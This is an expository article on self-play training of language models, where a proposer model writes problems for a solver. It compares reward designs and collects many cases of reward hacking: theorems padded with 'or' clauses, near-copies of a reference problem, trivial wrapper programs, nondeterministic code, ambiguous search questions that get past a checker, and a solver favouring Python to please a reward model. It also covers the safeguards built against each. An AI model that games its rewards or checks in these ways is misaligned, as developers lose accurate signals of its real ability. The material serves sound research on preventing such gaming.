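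This experiment did not test every difficulty reward. On their project page, Sundaram and colleagues say the reward favours problems that the solver gets right about half the time, but the formula in the paper gives a reward of 1 − *p* unless all 32 attempts fail. By the calculation used earlier for Absolute Zero, the average reward peaks at a solve rate of about 11 per cent. The reward was also averaged over 64 problems, so a poor problem could receive as much reward as a good one in the same set. A reward that peaked at 50 per cent and scored each problem separately might have done better.

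SOAR also takes a lot of computation. Each run used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. To test whether extra computation alone could explain the gain, Sundaram and colleagues gave ordinary training four times as many attempts per hard problem, and the MATH score reached only 12.4. But training a new solver took about 96 GPU-hours, so even four times that is far less than SOAR used.

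Training the proposer did not make it better at solving the hard problems itself, which suggests that writing useful problems and solving difficult ones are partly separate abilities. Sundaram reports in the slides for a later talk, *Self-improving at the Frontier of Learnability*, that new results on models with 8 billion parameters show the same trends.

### Estimating improvement from gradients

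*CompassPlay* (September 2026) uses gradients to estimate how useful a problem would be to the solver, without training a copy of the solver on it. A gradient gives, for each weight in the model, the rate at which an error measure changes as that weight increases. Training reduces the error by moving the weights in the direction opposite to the gradient.

In the coding experiments, CompassPlay starts with 32 reference mathematics problems and their correct solutions. It computes the gradient of the solver's average error on these problems, written *g*ᵣ, where the error is lower when the solver assigns higher probability to a correct solution. The proposer never sees the reference problems, and the tests don't include them.

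CompassPlay then takes a proposed puzzle with a verified solution and computes its gradient, *g*. A small training step on the puzzle would change the weights by −*ηg*, where *η* is the size of the step. The error on the reference problems would fall by approximately

*η*(*g* · *g*ᵣ)

The dot stands for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A small step on the puzzle should make the solver better at the reference problems if the product is positive, and worse if it is negative.

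The inner product also grows with the size of the puzzle's gradient, so a proposer could increase it without finding a more relevant puzzle. CompassPlay therefore divides by the lengths of both gradients, which gives the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = (*g* · *g*ᵣ) / (‖*g*‖ ‖*g*ᵣ‖)

The reward is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a model had only two weights and the reference gradient was (3, 4). A puzzle with the gradient (0.6, 0.8) would have an inner product of 5 and a cosine of 1. A second puzzle with the gradient (10, 0) would have an inner product of 30 but a cosine of only 0.6. The first puzzle would therefore get the higher reward, even though its inner product is smaller.

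A puzzle can earn this reward only if the solver gets it right in some but not all of eight attempts. CompassPlay recomputes both gradients as the solver changes, so a type of puzzle can lose value once the solver has learned what it teaches.

The estimate is approximate because it covers one small step and uses gradients for imitating a correct solution, while the solver learns by reinforcement from its own attempts. *CompassPlay* also tested gradients that match the reinforcement objective more closely, but they took 161 GPU-hours instead of 93 and produced lower accuracy. Using the cosine instead of the inner product raised the coding average from 56.0 to 58.3 and the mathematics average from 45.2 to 48.1. *CompassPlay* ran each of these variants only once.

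In principle, the cosine could give a low reward to the scrambled-number puzzle, because making an arbitrary 0 or 1 more probable has no obvious connection to solving mathematics problems. But gradients could also match because two solutions are written in a similar style, so this needs testing.

### Coding improved, but mathematics did not

*CompassPlay* compared three ways of training Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on Absolute Zero's puzzles, with the proposer and solver sharing weights. The scores below are averages on three coding tests and five mathematics tests over training steps 150 to 200. The ranges show one standard deviation across three runs. Solver-only training was run once.

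| Training | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.63 | 40.54 |
| Solver-only | 55.01 | 48.03 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 56.91 ± 0.72 | 47.72 ± 1.07 |
| CompassPlay's gradient reward | 58.41 ± 0.18 | 50.37 ± 2.87 |

On coding, the difficulty reward added 1.9 points to solver-only training, and the gradient reward added 3.4. Most of the improvement came from solving puzzles without any reward for the proposer. The gradient reward's 1.5-point advantage over the difficulty reward is large compared with the variation between runs.

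On mathematics, rewarding the proposer for difficulty gave no gain over training only the solver. Solver-only training scored 0.3 points higher, which is too small a difference to show that the reward did harm. The solver had practised only on code, so the mathematics tests measure whether its skills carried over. The difficulty reward seems to have made the proposer better at supplying coding practice, without making that practice more useful elsewhere.

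The individual tests make the result less clear. Solver-only training scored 66.1 on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 60.7 for the difficulty reward. On AMC23, which has only 40 problems, it scored 37.7, compared with 43.9. That gap is two or three problems, but the average gives AMC23 the same weight as every other test.

AMC23 also accounts for most of the gradient reward's advantage over solver-only training. Without AMC23, that advantage shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.6, and the mathematics averages are 51.2 for the gradient reward, 50.6 for solver-only training and 48.7 for the difficulty reward. More solver-only runs would show whether solver-only training's low AMC23 score was due to chance.

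In mathematics, the gradient reward beats the difficulty reward by 2.7 points. This is only about one and a half times the standard error of the difference, so the advantage is less certain than the one in coding. CompassPlay also has extra information in this comparison, because its reward uses 32 mathematics problems with solutions, while Absolute Zero's uses no outside problems. A gain in mathematics would show that this information is useful, but not that the proposer could have found the right direction without it.

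Computing the gradients takes time as well. A 200-step run took 95 GPU-hours on average with the gradient reward and 71 with the difficulty reward. When each was given 69 GPU-hours, the gradient reward led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics. With 40 GPU-hours each, the difficulty reward led in both.

*CompassPlay* also tested its own version of SOAR, because no public implementation was available. After 109 GPU-hours, the model scored 42.2 in coding and 33.2 in mathematics, both below its scores before training. This is weak evidence against SOAR's method. The run had only 20 proposer steps, compared with the 170 or 200 that Sundaram and colleagues used, and in their experiments the proposer's learning rate took the first 20 steps to reach its full value. *CompassPlay*'s version also used the same weights for both roles and a different training algorithm. The run does show that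 measured improvement provides little information for the compute it requires, since each step took 16 separate training runs but produced at most four different reward values for 256 problems.

### When the proposer copies the reference

The gradient reward failed in a different way when the proposer could see the reference problem. *CompassPlay* also trained models to prove theorems in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. The proposer and solver were separate copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each time, the proposer saw a seed, a theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new theorem. The reward compared the gradient for proving the new theorem with the gradient for the seed, which served as the reference problem.

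The easiest way to match a gradient is to copy the problem it came from. An exact copy with the same proof has a cosine of 1 but gives the solver nothing new to prove. By iteration 75, 96 per cent of the eligible theorems were near-copies, with a Jaccard similarity to the seed above 0.8. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that two statements share, divided by the number that appear in either. With the difficulty reward, near-copies had fallen below 1 per cent by iteration 40.

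To discourage copying, *CompassPlay* multiplied the cosine by 1 − *J*, where *J* is the statement's token similarity to the seed. A statement with all the same tokens as the seed then scores zero, and one that shares half of them scores half its cosine. This kept near-copies below 0.5 per cent from iteration 60 to 150.

A proposer could try to evade the penalty by renaming variables. For example, "a + b = b + a" and "x + y = y + x" state the same fact but share only the plus and equals signs, so their similarity is one third. A separate check, which made all names uniform before comparing statements, found that the proposer had not evaded the penalty this way. Pure renamings made up 77.5 per cent of eligible theorems with the original gradient reward at iteration 39, and 1.0 per cent with the novelty factor at iteration 40.

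The solver did no worse with the copying proposer than with the difficulty reward. It can keep learning even when the proposals are useless, because in every iteration it also attempts all the target theorems it has not yet proved. Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the solver trained with the copying proposer had proved three more of the 3,323 target theorems than the one trained with the difficulty reward. Adding the novelty factor increased the lead to about 14 theorems. Rewarding novelty alone left the solver about eight behind, so the gradient comparison did contribute.

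With the novelty factor, CompassPlay proved as many theorems in 93 iterations as the solver trained with the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40 per cent fewer GPU-hours. It proved only about 21 more in its last 57 iterations, so it finished with 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. Each method had a single run, so a difference of 21 theorems could be chance.

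## Problems that are hard for the wrong reasons

A proposer earns reward when the solver fails part of the time. It exploits the solver when fixing those failures would teach the solver nothing useful. For example, a solver gains nothing by correctly guessing whether a scrambled number is odd or even. A proposer can also target a weakness without exploiting it. DiagEvo's proposer wrote problems for a solver that kept forgetting to check the allowed values in an equation, and a solver that learns to check them will do better on equations from any source.

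A proposer that helps the solver and one that exploits its weaknesses look the same inside the training loop, because both write problems with a solve rate that earns a high reward. They differ in how much the solver improves on problems the proposer did not write. Almost any practice helps a little, so the fairest comparison would train a second solver on ordinary problems with the same solve rate. If the second solver improved much more on outside tests, the proposer's problems were hard for the wrong reasons.

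### This solver's weakness or any solver's

A proposer can write problems the solver can't solve without exploiting a weakness specific to that solver, as with the factoring puzzle. Researchers could test whether the problems exploit such a weakness by giving them to a different model.

Suppose two models each solve 40 per cent of ordinary problems. One of them then trains with a proposer until it solves only 25 per cent of the proposer's newest problems. If the other model also solves about 25 per cent of those problems, the proposer has found problems that are hard in general. If the other model still solves 40 per cent, the proposer has found a weakness specific to its own solver.

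This test would need fresh attempts from both models. A solver that failed seven of eight attempts at a problem was probably a little unlucky, and would do better on a new set of attempts. Without fresh attempts, almost any collection of problems would seem to target whichever solver's results were used to select it.

*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes two strategies that need no special knowledge of the solver. A dominant strategy gives the proposer its best possible reward whatever the solver does. For instance, a proposer that can write arbitrary programs could attach a test that passes at random a quarter of the time. According to the paper, such behaviour is hard to prevent while the proposer has that much freedom.

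The other strategy is tunnel vision, in which the proposer keeps to one narrow kind of problem and adjusts the difficulty. It could chain several moderately hard tasks together and require the solver to get every one right. Lengthening the chain as the solver improves would keep the solve rate steady, as would adding steps to a long but easy calculation. The paper concludes that developers shouldn't want the proposer and solver to exploit the rules fully, though they would want this in a two-player game such as Go.

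### Theorems padded with "or"

The most detailed evidence of a proposer drifting into bad problems comes from *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026). They started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, an open model trained to write proofs in Lean, and tried to prove as many of 3,323 fixed target theorems as possible. The Lean compiler checks every proof, so a wrong answer key can't explain a low solve rate. *CompassPlay* later used the same prover and the same number of targets.

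In each round, the proposer sees a target theorem that the solver has not yet proved and writes a simpler theorem that should help with it. The solver attempts every target and every new theorem eight times. It then trains on its correct proofs of the theorems it proved at most four times. Bailey and colleagues ran this for about 200 rounds, much longer than earlier projects, to study how self-play scales with more computation.

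The proposer's reward multiplies two scores. The difficulty score is 1 − *p*, where *p* is the solve rate, but it is zero if every attempt fails or if the theorem is among the easiest 30 per cent in its batch. The second score comes from the Guide, a copy of the starting model that acts as a judge and does not train during self-play. It reads the new theorem beside its target and rates three things: relevance from 0 to 5, complexity of the conclusion from 0 to 4, and redundancy, which is 1 if the theorem has needless premises and 0 otherwise. If the complexity is 3 or 4, the Guide's score is zero. Otherwise it is

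relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

A directly useful lemma with a single clean conclusion and no needless premises scores 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 out of 8. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the product of the two scores is 0.75 × 7 = 5.25. If the proposer places the same lemma among several unrelated alternatives, the product falls to zero. The system then rescales the products in each batch to run from 0 to 1.

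The formula penalizes messy theorems more strictly than irrelevant ones. A tidy theorem unrelated to its target still scores 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, provided it isn't trivial.

Bailey and colleagues then removed the Guide and rewarded the proposer for difficulty alone. The proposer began to write theorems whose conclusions joined several statements with "or". The share of its theorems with such conclusions rose above 80 per cent, compared with fewer than 10 per cent of the target theorems. Its conclusions also grew to nearly ten times the length of the targets' conclusions, on average. With the Guide, both measures stayed close to those of the targets.

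The proposer without the Guide also supplied far more theorems that the solver could prove and train on, but the extra theorems did not help the solver prove more targets. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of targets proved so far and estimated that it would level off at 67.1 per cent with the Guide and 65.5 per cent without it.

That gap amounts to about 53 theorems, but the estimate is imprecise. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the main run's curve to random halves of its data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1 per cent. Leaving out the last 30 per cent of the run lowered the ceiling by 1.6 per cent, about as much as the gap itself. The measured results are firmer evidence, because the run with the Guide was ahead at every point. But even the run without the Guide did substantially better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone, so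 the bad theorems reduced the benefit of self-play but did not eliminate it.

The change in the theorems is much larger than the change in the solver's results, but the Guide's role in preventing it should be interpreted with care. Bailey and colleagues wrote the rubric after reading the proposer's theorems from a long test run, and they instructed the Guide to mark down the flaws they had found, explicitly including "or" clauses. The experiment therefore shows that a proposer responds to a penalty for a known trick, but it does not show whether the Guide would notice a new one. The Guide also needed 2,048 sample judgements from GPT-4.1 mini before it reliably followed the required format.

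### Why "or" might pay

Bailey and colleagues report how common these theorems became, but don't analyse why the solver failed on them. A made-up theorem suggests one explanation. For every real number *x*, at least one of these is true:

- *x*² + 1 = 3*x*
- *x*³ < 2
- *x*² + 1 ≥ 2*x*

The third statement is always true, because *x*² + 1 − 2*x* is (*x* − 1)², which is never negative. The other two are false for most large numbers, so a prover that tries to prove either of them will fail. If there were four such statements, only one of them true, and the prover picked one at random, it would succeed about a quarter of the time. That is almost exactly the solve rate that gives the proposer the highest expected reward when the prover gets eight attempts and the reward is 1 − *p*, or zero if every attempt fails.

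Adding statements with "or" also makes the proposer less likely to get the zero reward for impossible theorems, because the whole theorem is provable if any one of its parts is. The proposer can therefore include several statements without identifying which one is true. This would explain why it produced more solvable theorems as the conclusions got longer.

Proposing such theorems is exploitation by the definition above, because practice on them would teach the solver to look for the easy part, which is of little use on targets that rarely contain an "or".

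The exploitation probably wasn't aimed at this particular solver, since any prover that writes a whole proof at once has to choose a part to prove and can choose badly. Bailey and colleagues also gave the proposer and the solver separate weights, so training one did not change the other. This kind of exploitation therefore doesn't need shared weights. However, the two models began as copies of the same prover, so the proposer could have started with some information about the solver's weak points.

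Two experiments would help show whether the proposer is exploiting one particular solver's weaknesses. Researchers could give the late theorems from the run without the Guide to an unrelated Lean prover of similar ability, and compare its success rate on them with its usual rate on the targets. They could also repeat the run with a different starting model. If that proposer also turned to "or", the reward and the Lean language would explain the habit better than the weaknesses of any one solver.

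### Freezing the proposer, or hiding the target

Bailey and colleagues tested two more variants. In one, they froze the proposer. In the other, they kept training it but stopped showing it the target theorems, and asked it only for an interesting theorem from a random area of mathematics.

| Version | Proposer sees a target | Proposer trains | Guide | Targets proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Most (estimated ceiling 67.1%) |
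| Without the Guide | Yes | Yes | No | Fewer (estimated ceiling 65.5%) |
| Frozen proposer | Yes | No | No | Fewer still, but more than with no proposer |
| No target shown | No | Yes | No | No more than with no proposer |

The frozen proposer couldn't develop new faults, but the solver soon mastered the range of theorems it wrote. The number of useful theorems fell during training, until the solver was training on little besides the targets. Over the whole run, a proposer that drifted into bad theorems still helped the solver more than one that never changed. Some of that benefit probably came before the drift, since the surplus of solvable theorems appeared only after about 4 million model outputs.

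Hiding the target did the most damage, so having a definite target mattered more for this solver than having a judge. The proposer still wrote many theorems that the solver could prove only with difficulty, but Bailey and colleagues call them completely useless for proving more targets. Neither this version nor the one without the Guide had a judge, so the difference between them comes from the target and the prompt that presented it.

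The proposer in Absolute Zero isn't shown a target either, yet its solver improved on outside tests. This may be because Absolute Zero began with models that had little training in reasoning, so many kinds of practice could help them. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, by contrast, had already been through large-scale reinforcement learning in Lean. Bailey and colleagues also counted only solved problems from the fixed target set, so theorems that were useless for those might still have improved the solver's proofs elsewhere.

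They offer one more sign that the full system's theorems helped. They looked back at the theorems the proposer had written for each of the last 300 targets the solver proved. As the solver came closer to proving a target, it could train on a growing share of the theorems written for it. Good stepping stones would produce this pattern, but so would a solver improving for any other reason, because it would begin to prove the easier theorem before the harder one.

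With the Guide, the 7-billion-parameter prover eventually proved more targets than the 671-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did in four attempts at each. The smaller model had far more than four attempts, so the result shows what long training can add but doesn't establish that the smaller model became the better prover.

### Earlier safeguards in theorem proving

*STP* (Dong and Ma, 2025) had already built several defences against bad theorems into a similar system. One model plays both roles with the same weights. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has proved, the proof, and a lemma (a smaller result) that the proof uses, and writes a new, related theorem. The solver attempts the new theorem 32 times. The proposer trains by imitating its own earlier theorems that pass a series of filters, rather than from a numerical reward.

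The solver must have proved the theorem at least once, but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. A correct proof must also use the given lemma, which keeps the new theorem connected to the old one. Dong and Ma then score each theorem by dividing the length of its shortest correct proof by the length of its statement, and their "elegance filter" discards the lowest-scoring fifth. A low score suggests that most of the statement is unnecessary. For example, a theorem of 200 symbols with a proof of 20 scores 0.1, while one of 40 symbols with a proof of 80 scores 2.

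One sample of the proposer's output shows the kind of decoration they had in mind. It takes three positive numbers that add up to 1 and asks, among other things, for a proof that

1/(*a* + *b* + *c*)² + 1/(*b* + *c* + *a*)² + 1/(*c* + *a* + *b*)² ≥ 3/4

Each bracket is just 1, so the left side is 3.

The elegance filter compares theorems only with one another. If every theorem in a batch became bloated, the filter would still remove only the worst fifth, and the proposer would go on imitating the rest. The Guide's rubric instead sets a fixed limit and gives no credit to a theorem that exceeds it.

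The last safeguard is meant to keep the new theorems varied. In early experiments, Dong and Ma found that after several rounds most new theorems were about algebraic manipulation, even when the proposer had started from a theorem in number theory. So when they train the proposer, they give more weight to new theorems that resemble the dataset's unproved ones, as measured by the model's hidden states. If many unproved theorems concern number theory, the few new theorems on that subject count for more. They cap the weights so that a handful of theorems can't dominate.

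Dong and Ma attribute the drift towards algebra partly to the dataset, which contains many inequalities. If so, the proposer moved towards the most familiar subject rather than finding a weakness in the solver. Running the same system on a dataset with few inequalities would test this, because a proposer targeting the solver's weaknesses should still drift towards algebra.

Training on the theorems that STP's proposer wrote helped the solver prove other theorems. Dong and Ma retrained the final model from scratch, once with the proofs of the proposer's theorems and once without them. On miniF2F, a set of school-level competition problems, the model solved 61.2 per cent with these proofs and 58.3 per cent without them. On the university-level ProofNet, the scores were 19.5 and 17.4 per cent. During self-play, the system proved 28.5 per cent of LeanWorkbook, its main training set; the previous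 best was 13.2 per cent. These results support the system as a whole but don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

Bailey and colleagues ran STP's published code on their own 3,323 targets. STP was ahead for roughly the first million model outputs, and then their system overtook it. The two systems differ in many ways, but one difference that may matter is that STP's proposer starts from theorems the solver has already proved, while their proposer starts from theorems the solver hasn't proved.

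### Complexity that adds nothing

Needless complexity also appears in systems very unlike a large language model trained on Lean. *Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) trained an agent from scratch, starting only from the axioms of a small area of mathematics. Its proposer was trained to propose theorems that were hard but provable. In some runs, the share that the agent could prove rose sharply because the proposer was mostly writing trivial theorems with new combinations of unnecessary assumptions. The most common conclusion was often 0 = 0. The agent had no training on human text, so it could hardly have learned this padding from human mathematics. This suggests that padding is an easy way to produce something new.

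The same paper warns against judging a proposer only by how sensible its theorems look. In arithmetic, the solver failed to prove many of the proposer's hard theorems, but its attempts still seemed to provide useful training data. Even a false theorem might be worth proposing if trying to prove it helps train the solver.

Zhao and colleagues met a related problem in Absolute Zero when they tried to make puzzles harder by construction. They asked the proposer to write new programs that used earlier ones as parts, so that difficulty would build up over time. The model often wrote a program that called the earlier one and returned its result unchanged:

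```python
def f(x):
    return g(x)
```

This satisfies the instruction, but the new puzzle is exactly as hard as the old one. Zhao and colleagues saw no significant benefit from composing programs and did not pursue it. They suggested that a stricter rule might help, with Python checking that *f* and *g* give different results. The proposer found an easy way to meet a formal requirement without exploiting the solver's weaknesses, and it would presumably have done so with any solver.

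A stricter rule would block only one workaround. The proposer could still add 1 to the result, which would make the two programs differ but hardly make the puzzle more instructive.

*Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) tries to reward the structure of a problem directly. Its proposer writes optimisation problems and earns nothing unless a program can find a definite best answer. The rest of the reward measures whether the problem's structure is informative for the solver. The system regularly tests new problems on the solver and uses those of medium difficulty to update this measure. The proposer can't earn more just by making a problem bigger. This reward produced better results than one based on the solve rate, which suggests that the solve rate alone misses something useful about a problem.

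### When the proposer wants the solver to fail

All these systems give the proposer little or no reward for a problem that the solver never gets right. Kuba, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training*, tried a simpler game without that safeguard. One model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, writes instructions in one role and follows them in the other. A separate reward model scores each answer by predicting how much people would like it. The solver is trained to raise this score, while the proposer's reward is the negative of the solver's average score, so the proposer gains when the solver does worse.

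Under this rule, the best instruction is one that nobody can follow well. The sample instructions that Kuba and colleagues print get closer to this as training continues. After 500 training steps, the proposer generated a question about how Montessori and traditional classrooms differ in their approach to student projects. After 1,000, it generated a request for a working submarine that could dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank, and after 1,500, a request for a new programming language combining Python and Haskell in under 1,000 characters. The solver's replies to the last two opened with a warning that the task might be impossible.

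Three samples can't establish a trend, but impossible requests would be hard for any model. Researchers could therefore test for them by having several unrelated models answer the late instructions and scoring the answers with the same reward model. Low scores for every model would mean the proposer had found bad requests, while low scores for Llama alone would mean it had found a weakness specific to Llama.

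Kuba and colleagues report that in some experiments the game eventually turned into "adversarial nonsense". In their main example, however, the solver learned to answer most requests in Python code, whether or not code was useful, because one reward model scored it highly. The solver was exploiting the reward model, and this would corrupt the proposer's reward too, since that reward depends on the same scores.

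To prevent this, Kuba and colleagues added a quality score. A frozen copy of the original model rates each exchange from 0 to 7, and the rating is added to both roles' rewards. Two of the seven points are for a clear instruction, and the other five depend on the answer. The proposer therefore earns more when its instruction leads to a helpful reply, which discourages requests that no one can satisfy. The game is no longer purely competitive, and they found that they could continue it more or less indefinitely.

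They used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with the original on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general requests. A model no better than the original would win about a third of the comparisons.

| Training | Wins when starting from the original model | Wins when starting after ordinary reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on Alpaca, an existing set of requests | 40.9% | 40.9% (starting point) |
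| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

The quality score made little difference in the first experiment. In the second, a model already trained on Alpaca got slightly worse after self-play without the score, but gained 2.2 points when the score was used. The gain was uneven, with the win rate rising from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent on one set of conversational questions but falling on a set of typical chatbot requests. Kuba and colleagues suspect it fell because the proposer's instructions had become too orderly. These runs used a more reliable reward model than the one that had favoured Python, so they don't measure how well the quality score prevents the worst failures.

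### Questions with too many right answers

*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) trains one model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. The proposer receives an answer, such as the name of a castle, runs several searches and writes a question that should lead to it. Its reward is also 1 − *p*, so it earns the maximum when every attempt by the solver fails. The system checks each question before the solver starts, because the proposer could otherwise earn the maximum reward by writing a question unrelated to the answer.

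The check gives a model the question and the documents that the proposer found while searching, but doesn't let the model search. If the model can't produce the intended answer from the documents, the system discards the question. If it can, the solver gets five attempts at the question, using the search engine but without the documents. The idea is to keep questions that are hard because the evidence is hard to find.

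The check made a large difference. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which averaged 41.5 on seven question-answering tests beforehand. Their published scores after self-play without the check average only 42.2. With the best form of the check, the average was 49.5. When they kept the check but froze the proposer, it was 44.2.

A proposer can still get past the check by writing a question that makes sense only to a reader who has the same documents. Lu and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a proposer that has found five biographies and asks, "Who is the earliest-born individual?" Anyone with those biographies can answer, but a solver with all of Wikipedia can't tell which people the question refers to.

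The paper also gives a real example. The proposer was given the answer Otis Williams, found his biography, and wrote the question "Temptations singer". Williams founded the Temptations, but the group has had many singers. The question passed the check because the documents featured Williams. The solver then ran its own searches. In one attempt it answered David Ruffin, who also sang with the group, and the system marked this wrong. In another it answered Williams and earned the reward.

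The solver's failure on this question doesn't reveal a weakness that training could fix, because any group of well-informed people would be divided in the same way. Training can only teach the solver to prefer Williams to Ruffin. For questions like this, testing a much stronger solver or asking a person to list every defensible answer is more informative than testing a second solver of similar ability. If the strongest available searcher still finds several defensible answers, the question is flawed.

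The proposer did not need access to the solver's weights for this trick either. The default checker is a separate, larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The trick works because the checker and the solver are given different information, which would be true whichever models filled those roles. Ambiguous programs can enter Python self-play in a similar way if developers remove the data gate, the filter that *Survive or Collapse* (2026) places between the proposer and the training pool.

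Lu and colleagues made the trick harder by mixing unrelated documents into the check. If these include other biographies, the earliest-born person may no longer be the intended answer. The proposer can't see which documents the system will add, so it does better by writing a question that clearly identifies its answer.

| Unrelated documents added to the check | Average on the seven tests |
|---|---|
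| No check at all | 42.2 |
| 0 | 46.9 |
| 1 | 46.2 |
| 4 | 49.5 |
| 7 | 45.3 |

Four documents gave the best result, and Lu and colleagues think seven confused the checker. The scores go down, up and down again, so some of the advantage of four may be chance. The gain from having any check is more convincing, because every version with a check scored at least three points higher than the version without one.

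A direct penalty for bad questions worked much worse. Lu and colleagues gave the proposer a reward of −0.1 instead of zero whenever a question failed the filters. Most early questions failed, so the penalty pushed the proposer away from nearly everything it wrote. Its output became more random, and the share of valid questions fell towards zero. Meanwhile, the solver's reward rose because the system kept filling its batches with questions the solver had already practised.

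## When the two roles stop challenging each other

Self-play can reach a point where both roles earn steady rewards but the solver no longer improves. At least three processes can cause this. The solver's attempts may agree on wrong answers, the proposer may keep rewording the same problems, or the problems may stop getting harder.

The rewards alone can't distinguish these processes. But an outside checker can reveal when the two roles agree on wrong answers, comparing new problems with earlier ones can reveal repetition, and testing the problems on a model of fixed ability can show whether they have stopped getting harder.

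### Rewarding the solver for agreement

The most detailed evidence on wrong agreement comes from *Survive or Collapse*, which used Qwen3-4B-Base in both roles. The solver had to predict the output of Python programs, as in Absolute Zero's deduction puzzles. The experiments varied the data gate and the rewards for both roles.

The solver's reward came either from Python, which marked each answer right or wrong, or from agreement among 16 attempts at the same problem. Under the agreement reward, an answer that ten of the 16 attempts gave earned 10/16. The proposer's reward was 1 − *p*, where *p* was the fraction of eight further attempts that were correct. To calculate *p*, the system compared these attempts either with Python's output or with the output the proposer had predicted for its own program.

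The data gate accepted a program only if it ran successfully and gave the same output twice, as in Absolute Zero. Without the gate, the system accepted every proposal it could read, including programs that crashed.

To check whether the results depended on Python, the researchers repeated the experiments in a small artificial language. Its expressions combine two whole numbers, *x* and *y*, using fifteen operators. For example, if *x* is 3 and *y* is 4, MAX(ADD(x, y), MUL(x, x)) is the larger of 7 and 9. Every valid expression has exactly one answer. The model had no earlier practice in this language.

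| Solver's reward | Answer key for the proposer's reward | Data gate | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in the small language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | None | None | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True answer | True answer | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreement | True answer | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | Proposer's own answer | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| True answer | True answer | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
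| True answer | Proposer's own answer | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Agreement | True answer | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Agreement | Proposer's own answer | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

Accuracy in Python rose to about 0.7 in all three runs with the gate on, even when neither reward used a true answer, and fell almost to zero in all four runs with the gate off. The researchers found the same difference when they tested the models on predicting a program's input and on writing code. The results in the small language are less certain because the test had only 150 expressions, which gives each score a standard error of about 0.04. The improvements there are modest, but the fall to 0.18 is much too large to be chance.

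Like a majority-vote label, this reward can reinforce a common mistake. Suppose ten of 16 attempts give the answer 12, and the other six give the correct answer, 15. Each wrong attempt receives a reward of 0.63 and each correct one 0.38, so training makes 12 more probable. Once all 16 attempts give 12, each receives the full reward even though the answer is wrong.

The researchers tracked this by subtracting the solver's true accuracy from its average agreement reward. With the gate off, the gap reached about 1.0 within roughly 200 steps, which means the solver's attempts almost always agreed with each other and were almost never right.

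The gate prevented this without giving the solver any answers. It probably worked because correct attempts at a sound program all reach the same output, while mistaken ones tend to differ, so the most common answer is often right. A program that crashes has no correct output, so attempts can agree on it only through a shared habit. *Survive or Collapse* found that once the solver had settled on its habit, faulty problems earned a lot of reward and so had a lot of influence on training, because agreement was easiest to reach on ambiguous problems.

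### When the true answer is arbitrary

Checking answers with Python did not save the solver when the gate was off. The proposer had begun to write programs whose output depended on accidents such as the order in which Python happens to store items. A made-up program shows the problem:

```python
def f(words):
    return list(set(words))[0]
```

Python can arrange a set of words differently each time it starts. Given "red", "blue" and "green", this program may return any of the three. A solver that guesses will match the recorded output about a third of the time, close to the solve rate that gives the proposer the highest reward under Absolute Zero's rule. The gate would reject the program whenever the second run returned a different word, about two times in three.

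Without the gate, solvers rewarded for true answers in the small language stayed near their starting accuracy. The language's expressions can't have ambiguous outputs. Some, such as those that divide by zero, have no answer, but every attempt at them presumably scores zero, so the solver learns nothing from them.

Arbitrary answers alone should also have left the Python solver roughly where it started. Its fall from 0.14 to almost zero suggests that it learned to answer in a way that earned reward on faulty programs but failed on normal ones.

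*Survive or Collapse* concludes that a strict gate is enough to keep training stable whatever the rewards. This holds for the combinations it tested, but training can be stable without being useful. For example, the scrambled-number puzzle would pass this gate.

### A better-informed proposer

With the gate off and the solver rewarded for agreement, training in Python collapsed in fewer steps when the proposer's reward used true answers than when it relied on the proposer's own, even though using true answers might seem safer. *Survive or Collapse* calls this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. It attributes the faster collapse to the proposer writing clean, well-structured problems, on which the solver's attempts converge fastest, whether or not they are right.

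The evidence for this paradox is limited. Both Python runs ended near zero and differed only in how fast they got there. In the small language, the solver with the better-informed proposer finished well ahead, at 0.38 compared with 0.18. More runs would show whether the faster collapse in Python was due to chance.

### A small leak in the gate

The researchers also tested gates that let through a fixed share of the programs that failed the check. A 5 per cent leak admits 5 per cent of the failing programs, so the share of training problems that are faulty also depends on how many proposals fail. If half failed, for instance, about one admitted problem in 21 would be faulty.

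In these runs, the solver earned reward for agreement and the proposer's reward used its own answers. A 5 per cent leak raised the gap between agreement and true accuracy on the training problems from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on separate test problems of the same kind hardly changed, from 0.674 under the strict gate to 0.668. It was 0.651 with a 20 per cent leak, but fell to 0.004 with a 40 per cent leak.

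Even this collapse did not show up in a broader average that included other kinds of problem. With a 40 per cent leak, that average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value, and it fell below that value only when the leak reached 70 per cent. A developer who watched only a broad benchmark average would therefore have noticed the trouble very late. The gap on the training problems gave a much earlier warning, but measuring it requires true answers.

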